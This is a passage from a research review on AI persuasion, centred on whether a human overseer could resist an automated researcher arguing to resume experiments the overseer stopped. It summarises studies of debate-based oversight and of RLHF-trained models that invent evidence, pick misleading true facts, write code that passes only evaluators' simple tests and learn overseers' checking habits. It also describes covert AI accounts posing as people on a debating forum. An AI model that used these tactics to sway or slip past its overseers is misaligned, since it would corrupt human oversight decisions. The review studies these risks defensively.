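But falsehood itself didn't seem to make the models more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, telling one model to make up information led it to make more inaccurate claims but didn't make it more persuasive. Accuracy seems to suffer because the model makes so many claims. Overall, 81% of claims in those experiments were accurate. The spring 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

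Selecting for persuasiveness also lowered accuracy a little. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would persuade a person most. They then had open-source models write at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made the models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, although nobody had asked for false claims. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a similar problem in AI research, where training on human approval could favour mistakes that reviewers don't catch.

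### Whether an expert could check the claims

There are several possible reasons why making more claims persuades people, and the 2026 data cannot separate them. Each claim may add a little to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular listener. Or people may take a long list as a sign that the case is strong.

How much expertise helps would depend on why a long list of claims persuades people. If they respond to the list's length, experts should do well, since irrelevant neuroscience did not impress the neuroscience experts in the earlier experiments. If each claim adds a little, an expert who refutes half of them should be persuaded less. But if one appealing argument is enough, an expert might refute 36 claims and still be persuaded by the 37th.

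Checking also takes time. Suppose an automated researcher's memo contains 37 claims and 7 are false, about the same share as in the 2025 experiments. At five minutes per claim, an overseer would need just over three hours to check them all. In one hour, they could check 12. If they chose the 12 at random, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim, which would be a useful warning about the rest, but on average they would miss between four and five of the 7 false claims.

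If the whole case for resuming the experiments rests on one false claim, 12 random checks would find it only 32% of the time. But experts in the field can often see which claim the argument depends on and check it first, which may help more than being able to check each claim quickly.

Research claims can be slower to check than political ones. Anyone can look up how many homes Britain built last year, but an overseer may have to train another model to check whether a new training method still works on a different dataset.

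However, an overseer can automate some of the checking. For the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. A model can therefore help check large numbers of claims when the answers are already on the web, but it would be less useful for unpublished results that only the automated researcher has analysed.

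An overseer could also limit the length of the AI's case. The restricted condition suggests this would make the AI less persuasive, but it might remove good arguments along with bad ones. These experiments can't show whether shorter arguments lead to better decisions.

### Arguing back

A listener can also resist persuasion by raising objections, but people seem to do this less when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their opinions more.

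Tomaino attributes this to people's belief that AI cannot change its mind. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many described its position as fixed or hard-coded. They saw little point in arguing with it, so they thought of fewer objections.

Other evidence is mixed on whether recognising an AI changes how persuasive it is. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, participants who thought their opponent was an AI had 37% higher odds of agreeing with it more afterwards. This may be because people guessed that a well-argued case came from an AI, rather than because that belief made them easier to persuade. But PsyPost reports that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI.

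An overseer may have more reason to argue back than the participants in Tomaino's experiments did, because an automated researcher can act on an objection by running a new test or dropping a claim. But an overseer can also refuse a request without giving reasons, an authority the participants didn't have. Someone who relies on that authority and listens to a long case without stating objections may never notice that they have no good answer to it, or that they have one and haven't used it. It therefore isn't clear whether overseers would argue back more or less than the participants did.

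### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

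The elaboration likelihood model predicts that opinions fade faster when people adopt them without much thought. The AI's long, fast messages may have left people less time to think than the humans' short ones. If so, the AI's effects should have faded faster, but 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. This is weak evidence that people engaged with what the AI said and were not simply overwhelmed by it.

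An automated researcher could also raise the same dispute every week. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) studied 770 Italian adults who each talked to the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks. The topics were climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments. Most participants' ratings changed little, and people who were highly convinced at first rarely became much less so.

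This is some evidence that repetition alone doesn't wear people down. But there was no control group, and the web platform prompted participants to challenge the model early in each conversation, for example by asking whether it was sure. An overseer who gets a weekly request to restart an experiment might not be prompted to do this.

### Whether knowing more about the topic protects people

In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 traits of the people being persuaded and found that only two changed the AI's lead over humans. One was knowledge of the issue. As mentioned earlier, the lead was smaller among people who knew more (5.4 points instead of 7.0).

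That is a 23% drop in the lead, but the AI's own effect may have dropped by more or less than that. If knowledge weakens every persuader by the same proportion, the AI's effect would also fall by 23%, from about 14 points to about 11. If knowledgeable people are as open to the AI as other people are, but more open to human persuaders, the AI's effect would not fall. Even an effect of about 11 points would be larger than the coached debaters' effect on the average participant.

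The other trait was initial opinion. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people initially more opposed to the stance and 3.7 points among those initially more favourable, who had less room to move. In the 2025 experiments, the AI's own effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed, compared with 9.4 overall. An overseer who has stopped an experiment starts out opposed to resuming it, so the larger figures may be more relevant.

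Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the AI's own effect on better-informed people more directly in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They asked 1,523 Americans for their views on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Most participants talked with a model for three minutes before answering on a topic, and the rest answered without a conversation. Some models were instructed to argue for a conservative or liberal position, while others just discussed the topic.

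Aldahoul and colleagues planned in advance to test whether several traits changed the effect, including how widely people followed the news, their interest in politics, and their familiarity with language models. None made a significant difference after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, although people more interested in politics seemed to move somewhat less when the model argued for a side. The experiment therefore offers no good evidence that being well informed protects people, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit. How widely people follow the news is also a poor measure of how much they know.

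The instructions made a much larger difference. Models told to argue for a side moved people 10.6 points further than models told only to discuss the topic, and discussion alone had no detectable effect. An automated researcher that reports its results neutrally might therefore influence an overseer far less than one that defends its conclusion, as the one in the opening case does.

Other traits that might seem protective sometimes went along with more persuasion. Carrillo and colleagues found that people with a higher need for cognition, who enjoy hard thinking, reported changing their opinions more, as did people who trusted language models more. The result for need for cognition fits the elaboration likelihood model if the AI's arguments were strong, because people who think harder should respond more to a good argument. But the changes were self-reported, and people who enjoy thinking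 may be more willing to say that a conversation changed their mind. Without a control group, the study also can't support the claim in its title that AI persuades only susceptible people.

Familiarity with AI may not protect people from persuasion either. Yazan and colleagues found that participants who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly were more likely to make the decision the assistant argued for, even though they trusted its competence less. The researchers suggest that these participants may have overrated their ability to judge its advice. However, self-ratings partly measure confidence, and other research using objective tests has linked lower AI literacy to greater receptivity to AI.

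The best-informed participants in a survey may still lack professional expertise. Someone who reads about housing policy every week may know more than most of the sample and still be unable to say how economists estimate the effect of rent controls. An overseer may have spent ten years running experiments like the one in dispute, and can ask for the data. If McGuire was right that people with moderate knowledge can be the easiest to persuade, even a clear trend among survey participants could reverse at a specialist's level of knowledge.

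## Experiments on questions with a right answer

Policy questions have no agreed right answer, but an overseer's question usually does. For example, the gains in the stopped experiments either come from a flawed test or they don't, and later evidence may show which. Quiz questions, some investment choices and questions about a story also have right answers, so researchers can randomly assign an AI to argue for the right or the wrong one. Arguments for the wrong answer would fail if only the truth persuaded people, and would work as well as arguments for the right answer if only the AI's skill at arguing mattered.

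### A quiz with a persuader

In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, 888 people each answered ten questions and another 354 acted as persuaders. The researchers paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid the human persuaders when a quiz taker gave the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

Participants chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For the human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Claude's lead was therefore about three times as large when it argued for a wrong answer. This may be partly because most people already knew the right answer, which left Claude little room to outperform the humans when arguing for it.

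Compliance includes answers that people would have given anyway, so a comparison with people who took the quiz alone, and got 70.2% right, gives a better estimate of how many answers Claude changed. Claude's arguments for the right answer raised accuracy by 12.2 points, correcting about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong (12.2 ÷ 29.8). Its arguments for the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, making wrong about 22% of the answers that would have been right (15.1 ÷ 70.2). These are net figures, since comparing groups can't show which individuals changed their answers.

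By this estimate, people were about twice as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. But they had 2.4 right answers for each wrong one, so by the inequality given earlier, they would have had to be more than 2.4 times as likely to give up a wrong answer for Claude's arguments to help on balance. If Claude had disputed every answer, it would have led people to correct 12 answers in every 100 and abandon 15 right ones.

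Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on. Participants' rate of compliance with Claude started about 13 points above their rate with the human persuaders and fell by about 1 point with each question, while the rate for the humans stayed level. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Compliance on those fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points by the end of the quiz, but did not fall significantly when Claude argued for the right answer. The researchers found the same pattern when they tested DeepSeek v3 in a follow-up study.

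One likely reason is that people caught the AI arguing for something they knew to be false. Liu and colleagues looked for cases in which someone stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. Compliance averaged 72.6% before such an experience and 60.5% after it. Compliance with human persuaders hardly changed. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and people who catch an AI once may be more sceptical to begin with.

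This is some of the best evidence that expertise could help an overseer. Experts know the answers to more of the questions in their field, so they have more chances to catch a bad argument and become warier of the next one. But Claude was wrong on half of the quiz questions. If an automated researcher is wrong once in twenty disputes, an overseer will rarely catch it, and months of sound arguments may make the overseer less careful.

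### Two funds, one of them always worse

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment at the University of Bayreuth in which participants set up a savings plan with real money at stake. Unlike the quiz takers, who had to rely on memory, they had all the information they needed to check the AI's advice. Each person first decided how many of 100 units to invest in an index fund in each of six periods. They then learned the fees of two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%.

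Someone who invests 80 units per period keeps (80 − 2) × 0.91 = 71.0 with provider A and (80 − 6) × 0.97 = 71.8 with provider B, before any change in the index. The index then multiplies both amounts by the same factor, so provider B is better whether the market rises or falls. For someone who invests 40 units, the same calculation gives 34.6 and 33.0, so provider A is better. Provider B becomes the better choice above about 67 units. Each participant therefore had one better provider, regardless of their attitude to risk.

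Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better provider. Others could ask a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, which the researchers had secretly told to promote one of the two providers. The share choosing the better provider rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 29.3 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. When the researchers simply asked the chatbot which provider was better, it was correct 99% of the time.

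Greubel and colleagues expected people to be more sceptical of a chatbot that belonged to their bank, but the bank's ownership made no significant difference, even though participants knew the bank could profit from their choice. An overseer who knows an automated researcher is defending its own work may not discount its arguments much either.

The researchers also tested human advisers who earned a commission if the investor chose the provider they were promoting. Some were ordinary participants, and a smaller group said they worked as financial advisers. The table applies the calculation from the quiz to both experiments. The last column gives the break-even ratio for a persuader who disputes every answer.

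| Persuader | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 22% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Quiz: paid humans | 26% | 11% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Funds: neutral chatbot | 65% | 46% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Funds: lay advisers | 45% | 23% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Funds: professional advisers | 51% | 40% | 1.3 | 1.8 |

In both experiments, the AI changed more answers than the ordinary people acting as persuaders, but had a lower ratio. The same was true of the professional advisers. Greater skill seems to have helped wrong arguments more than right ones. The ratios are rough, though, particularly for the professionals, who advised only 200 investors.

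The experiment also provides slight evidence that competence may not protect people from a chatbot's influence, since the group that chose better without advice lost about the same share of its correct choices as the other group. People who had invested 67 units or more, for whom provider B was better, tended to have higher financial literacy, and 87.7% of them chose correctly without advice. Only about 48% did when the chatbot promoted the worse provider, a relative drop of about 45%. Among people who had invested less, 28.1% chose correctly without advice and 15.8% did with the neutral chatbot, a relative drop of about 44%.

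However, some of them may have been right by luck. Provider B had the lower management fee, so anyone who picked the fund with the lower percentage would have chosen it. A person following that rule may have had no answer when the chatbot pointed out the higher purchase fee, while someone who had done the multiplication would have had one. Similarly, an overseer who stops an experiment on a correct hunch could be less able to answer an objection than one who stops it for the right reason.

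### Making people believe conspiracy theories, and talking them out of it

The funds meant little to the participants before the experiment, whereas an overseer may have held a view about a research method for years. Studies of conspiracy theories come closer to the overseer's situation, because the participants choose a claim they have already thought about. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in a wide range of conspiracy theories. This was encouraging, but the study only tested arguments against the theories, almost all of which were false.

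Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its safety training lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for it. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results, lowering belief by 12.9 points and raising it by 11.9.

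On average, the AI was not detectably more persuasive when it argued against the conspiracy theories than when it argued for them, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. People rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative. But large shifts in belief were more common when the AI argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Large shifts matter for reversals, which require someone to change sides.

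In the third experiment, GPT-4o had instructions to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model still reduced belief by 11.0 points when it argued against a conspiracy theory, but raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for one. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so and often argued against the theory instead. Even when it did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than before.

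Some of the effect remained, however, because a model can mislead people with true statements by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context that would explain them. Across the first three experiments, arguments for conspiracies still raised belief by 5 to 12 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. An overseer who checks each claim in an automated researcher's memo could therefore find no errors and still come to the wrong conclusion. Experts are more likely to know what the memo left out, but if it omitted one of the AI's own failed runs, even an expert would have to find it in the experiment logs.

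The fourth experiment compared newer models that had their usual safety training and were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the conspiracy, which lowered belief by 14.0 points. So how much an AI misleads people depends heavily on what its developer has trained it to refuse.

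Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments to look for traits that made people easier to persuade. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent AI users changed theirs less. More educated people were slightly harder to persuade. Overseers are highly educated and use AI every day, which weakly supports the idea that they would be more resistant than the public. But they may also trust AI more than most people do, which would make them easier to persuade.

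After each conversation that promoted a conspiracy, a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this correction reduced belief by 19.2 points, leaving people about 6 points less convinced than before either conversation. Belief that an AI had just created was therefore easy to undo when another AI argued against it.

### Two AIs in front of a judge

In 2018, the AI safety researchers Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge who knows less than they do, so that the judge hears both sides from the start. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so a debater would do best by telling the truth. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI or person argues for an answer chosen at random and the judge can ask questions. Consultancy more closely resembles an overseer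 hearing an automated researcher argue its case.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues mostly used university debaters as stand-ins for future AIs. The debaters had read a science fiction story. The judge had not, and had to choose between two answers to a question about it. Debaters could show the judge short passages from the story, which the software confirmed were genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one person. When that person argued for the wrong answer, the judge chose it 40% of the time.

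By comparison, GPT-4 was bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges who heard it argue alone were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. They apparently noticed when its case was weak. Debates between two copies of GPT-4 helped judges no more than one copy arguing alone.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. Human judges who saw only the question, without the story it was about or any arguments, got 60% right. Judges got 78% right when one AI argued for an answer and 88% when two AIs debated, about the same as people in earlier research who could read the story.

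Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were, this time with an AI as the judge. The judge became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advocates did. Selecting for persuasiveness had improved the lone advocates' arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones, as one would expect from the ratios in the quiz and fund experiments. In a debate, an equally skilled opponent can point out the flaws in arguments for wrong answers.

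These results come from old models and from judges who couldn't see the story. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and scientific and technical questions. Its experiments included 507 people, who answered before and after hearing the arguments. The table compares the results for human judges in the three studies.

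| Experiment | Without arguments | After one advocate | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues, one advocate | 51% | 49% | – |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41% | – | 58% |

In the 2026 experiment, hearing one advocate did not make people more accurate, but it may still have changed their answers. The advocate was wrong half of the time, so it could have corrected some answers and made as many others wrong. Debate raised accuracy by 16 points, but the people in that group happened to start below 50%. Choosing new answers at random would also have raised their accuracy toward 50%, so the true benefit of debate may be smaller.

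In the experiments with stories, a single advocate helped the judges a lot, even though it was wrong just as often. This was probably because the judges could trust the quotations. Even an advocate for the wrong answer had to reveal some of the text, and a careful judge could use it. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did worse when the debaters could not quote the story. Similarly, an automated researcher's memo would be more useful to an overseer if it linked each claim to the raw data than if it only described the data.

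### When the AI believes what it argues

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the AI which side to argue. An automated researcher usually argues for its own conclusions, so its wrong arguments are ones it also found convincing, or at least had some reason to make.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this with AI judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When a single AI argued for the answer it would have chosen, the judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. It was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, so the judges did fairly well mostly by accepting its answers, including its mistakes. When a second AI argued the other side, the judges were much better at noticing mistakes but also rejected more correct answers.

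Part of the reason may be that the questions an AI gets wrong are harder than average, so the judge is more likely to get them wrong too. This could limit how much an overseer's expertise helps. If an automated researcher misreads a result because of an assumption everyone in the field makes, the overseer probably makes it too. But an expert might immediately spot an error that a human wouldn't make. The judges in this study were weaker AI models, so we can't tell from it how human experts would do.

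Debate was also less useful when the judge could see everything the debaters could. Kenton and colleagues found that it then had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An overseer who understands a problem better than the AI may therefore gain little from hearing two AIs debate it. The overseer would gain more from a debate about, say, an analysis of 10,000 training runs that only the AIs have examined.

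Few overseers have someone to argue the other side when an automated researcher asks them to reverse a decision, but they could ask a second AI to defend the decision. The second AI would need to have access to the same data and be about as capable as the first, since a weak defence could make the case for a reversal look stronger than it is. In 46% of the human debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence.

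Another option is to ask more people. Carro and colleagues had several judges each read a debate, then combined their answers, giving more weight to the more confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 46% to 65%. Having the judges discuss the question afterwards did not improve accuracy further. For an overseer, this suggests collecting colleagues' verdicts separately before any meeting.

These protections may weaken as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a paper about using debate to train models, describes a 2025 study of four oversight games. In that study, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the AI, but the success rate fell in every game as the AI grew stronger.

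### Judges who know the subject or can see the evidence

None of the debate experiments used experts as judges. Researchers study debate as a way to supervise AIs that know more than people do, so they deliberately choose judges who can't answer the questions themselves. Michael and colleagues hid the story from their judges, and Carro and colleagues recruited judges from outside the relevant fields.

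An overseer has both kinds of help that these judges lacked. Access to the evidence should prevent one common error. In 52% of the wrong answers that judges gave after questioning a lone human advocate, the judge had failed to get the key passage out of a dishonest advocate. An overseer can open the logs without asking. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges did better when they read the article themselves than in any other setup, including debate.

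An overseer who knows the subject also starts with an opinion, whereas the judges of the story questions had none. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people who already held views about the pandemic judged 70.1% of COVID-19 claims correctly after a debate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who were less confident beforehand seemed to gain slightly more from debate, but the difference could be due to chance. These studies can't show whether a strong opinion would help overseers overall, because it protects those who are right but hinders those who are wrong.

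### Evaluators who had the evidence but little time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, came closest to testing people who had both evidence and relevant skills. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people approve of. To find out whether this training makes a model more accurate or only more convincing, the researchers compared the same models before and after it, without telling the models to deceive anyone.

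In one task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether a model had answered a question about a story correctly. Unlike the judges in the debate experiments, they could read the story, but it was typically thousands of words long. In the other task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

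Training made the models' work more convincing without making it noticeably more correct. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers to the story questions, and how often they misjudged a program, either by approving an incorrect one or rejecting a correct one. The two versions of the story task used different models of human approval in training.

| Task and measure | Before training | After training |
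|---|---|---|
| Story questions, approval learned from judgements of similar answers: wrong answers approved | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, approval learned from general chatbot ratings: wrong answers approved | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: all judgements that were mistaken | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The programmers also approved wrong programs more often, by 18.3 points. The model's training explains why their skills and ability to run the code did not prevent this. In a pilot study, the researchers had noticed that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. The model learned to write programs that passed such tests and failed harder ones. Its code also became less readable and contained fewer of the common mistakes that programmers look for.

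On the story questions, the trained models invented evidence or selected passages that supported their answers, then built consistent arguments from this material. This resembles the misleading use of true facts in the conspiracy experiments, except that it arose from training on approval.

The study has clear limits as evidence about overseers. The programmers were ten students, and the models were small even for 2024. Ten minutes is far less time than a research decision should get, and an engineer with a day could write much harder tests. The evaluators were also judging finished work, so nobody was trying to talk them out of an earlier decision.

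But a model can also learn to pass harder tests if its training rewards that. Later research has found the same problem in debate. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training against a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. An expert's checking habits are most useful against an AI that has not been trained on them. If an automated researcher is rewarded in training whenever overseers approve its work, it may learn which graphs they look at first and which analyses they rarely rerun. Overseers could make this harder by varying their checks between disputes and keeping some out of the AI's training.

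## Field studies in online forums and everyday chatbot use

In nearly all the experiments described so far, people had agreed to interact with a persuader, usually for pay. Outside a study, they could have ignored the AI or stopped reading. Two field studies tested AI persuasion under more ordinary conditions. In one, the AI changed minds far more often than human commenters did, and in the other it had almost no effect.

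### AI comments on a debating forum

r/ChangeMyView is a community of almost 4 million users on the website Reddit. Someone posts an opinion, and other users try to argue them out of it. If a comment leads the poster to reconsider or modify the opinion, the poster awards it a delta (Δ).

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum without disclosing that language models had written them. They reported their results in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each post, models drafted 16 replies, and another model picked the best through a knockout tournament. An account then waited at least ten minutes before posting the winner, so that the response time would look human. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

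The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

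The table compares the AI's comments with those of human users. Regular users had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The most successful persuaders had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among the most successful persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
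| AI, personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

Personalization again made little difference, and the model trained on successful human comments did worst. In the abstract, "experts" means the most successful persuaders, whose expertise was in arguing. The researchers did not measure how much the posters knew about their topics, so the experiment can't show whether knowledge made them harder to persuade.

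One weakness of the comparison with human users is that the researchers excluded posts that later disappeared from the forum, leaving 478 of the 1,061 posts the AI had commented on. If posters who ignored the AI were more likely to delete their posts, this exclusion would inflate the AI's success rate. If deletions were equally common in every condition and none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the generic rate would fall to about 7.6%, still nearly three times the human average.

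The study also had no control group of posts without an AI comment. Without the AI comment, some posters might have given a delta to a human who made the same argument, so the rates don't show how many people changed their minds because of the AI.

The AI could also pretend to be human, an advantage that an automated researcher would lack. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify the 1,532 AI comments that the forum's moderators later released. In 42.9% of them, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal history. It appealed to personal experience in 64.7% and to outside sources in 74.8%. Most human comments on the forum make no claim to authority. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test which of these tactics earned deltas.

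An automated researcher can't pose as a trauma counsellor to an overseer who knows it is an AI. It can still cite outside sources, and it can appeal to real experience because it ran the experiments. Being open about being an AI wouldn't necessarily make it less persuasive either, since Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI.

### An experiment without consent

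The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a counsellor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking it, and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. The moderators replied that they had often helped researchers who asked first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its users.

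The university's ethics committee had told the researchers beforehand that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. After the moderators complained, the lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first declined to block publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit then announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* quotes a university spokesman as saying they did so "of their own accord".

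The delta rates come from a short abstract that the researchers wrote while the experiment was still running. It doesn't explain how the deleted posts might have affected the results. The released comments are not labelled by condition, so outsiders can't use them to check the comparison between generic and personalized arguments. Some forum users also asked how the researchers knew all the posters were human.

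### People who ask for counterarguments

The posters cared enough about their opinions to write them up, and nobody paid them to read the replies. So the experiment is some evidence that AI can persuade people outside paid surveys. But the posters had asked for counterarguments and probably chose opinions they were willing to reconsider. The forum's rules also require every direct reply to challenge the post in some way, so a poster sees many objections and few defences.

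A delta can also mark a small concession. In a discussion the researchers use as an example, a poster argued that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more than other teachers. The poster gave a delta to a commenter who proposed raising every teacher's pay, and agreed that all teachers should earn enough, but didn't say the original idea was wrong. An overseer could similarly accept one of an automated researcher's objections and still keep the experiments stopped.

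Like the forum's users, researchers belong to a community that values changing one's mind in response to evidence. An overseer whose colleagues respect people who admit mistakes may find it easier to reverse a decision. This could make the overseer more likely to accept both correct and incorrect arguments, raising both *w* and *r*, and we can't tell from the norm alone which would rise more.

However, the forum's 17% is a poor estimate of how often an overseer would reverse a decision. Posters choose which opinions to put up for debate, while an automated researcher could contest the decisions its overseer is most sure about. Reversing a decision also uses computing time and may embarrass an overseer who defended it, while a poster loses nothing by awarding a delta.

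### Eight weeks of passing remarks

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people who had not asked for counterarguments. They built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it. The participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, but they chose what to discuss.

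After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot received hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was to argue in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation had turned to a related topic, such as jobs or taxes. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. One of these groups, of 632 people, also had a single conversation at the end of the eight weeks with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

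Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved participants' attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about zero to 0.069, while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. If participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the overt conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert persuasion would have shifted it by 1 point, and that shift could be due to chance.

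One reason is that 40% of the covert group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it relates to everyday concerns about money and work. After five weeks, the chatbot had raised it with only a third of the group, so the researchers changed the service to include an economic news story and suggested questions about the economy.

But limited exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people the chatbot reached:

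0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

The overt conversation's effect was about ten times as large as that of the covert remarks. Roughly a factor of two arose because the chatbot failed to reach many people, and a factor of five because it was less persuasive to the people it did reach. If the remarks had been as persuasive as the overt conversation to the people they reached, their average effect would have been about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18.

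The remarks were short, with sentences naming basic income totaling a median of 54 words in the covert conversations and 212 in the overt one. Repeating them didn't seem to help. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive remarks as the third with the fewest openings, but their attitudes moved no further.

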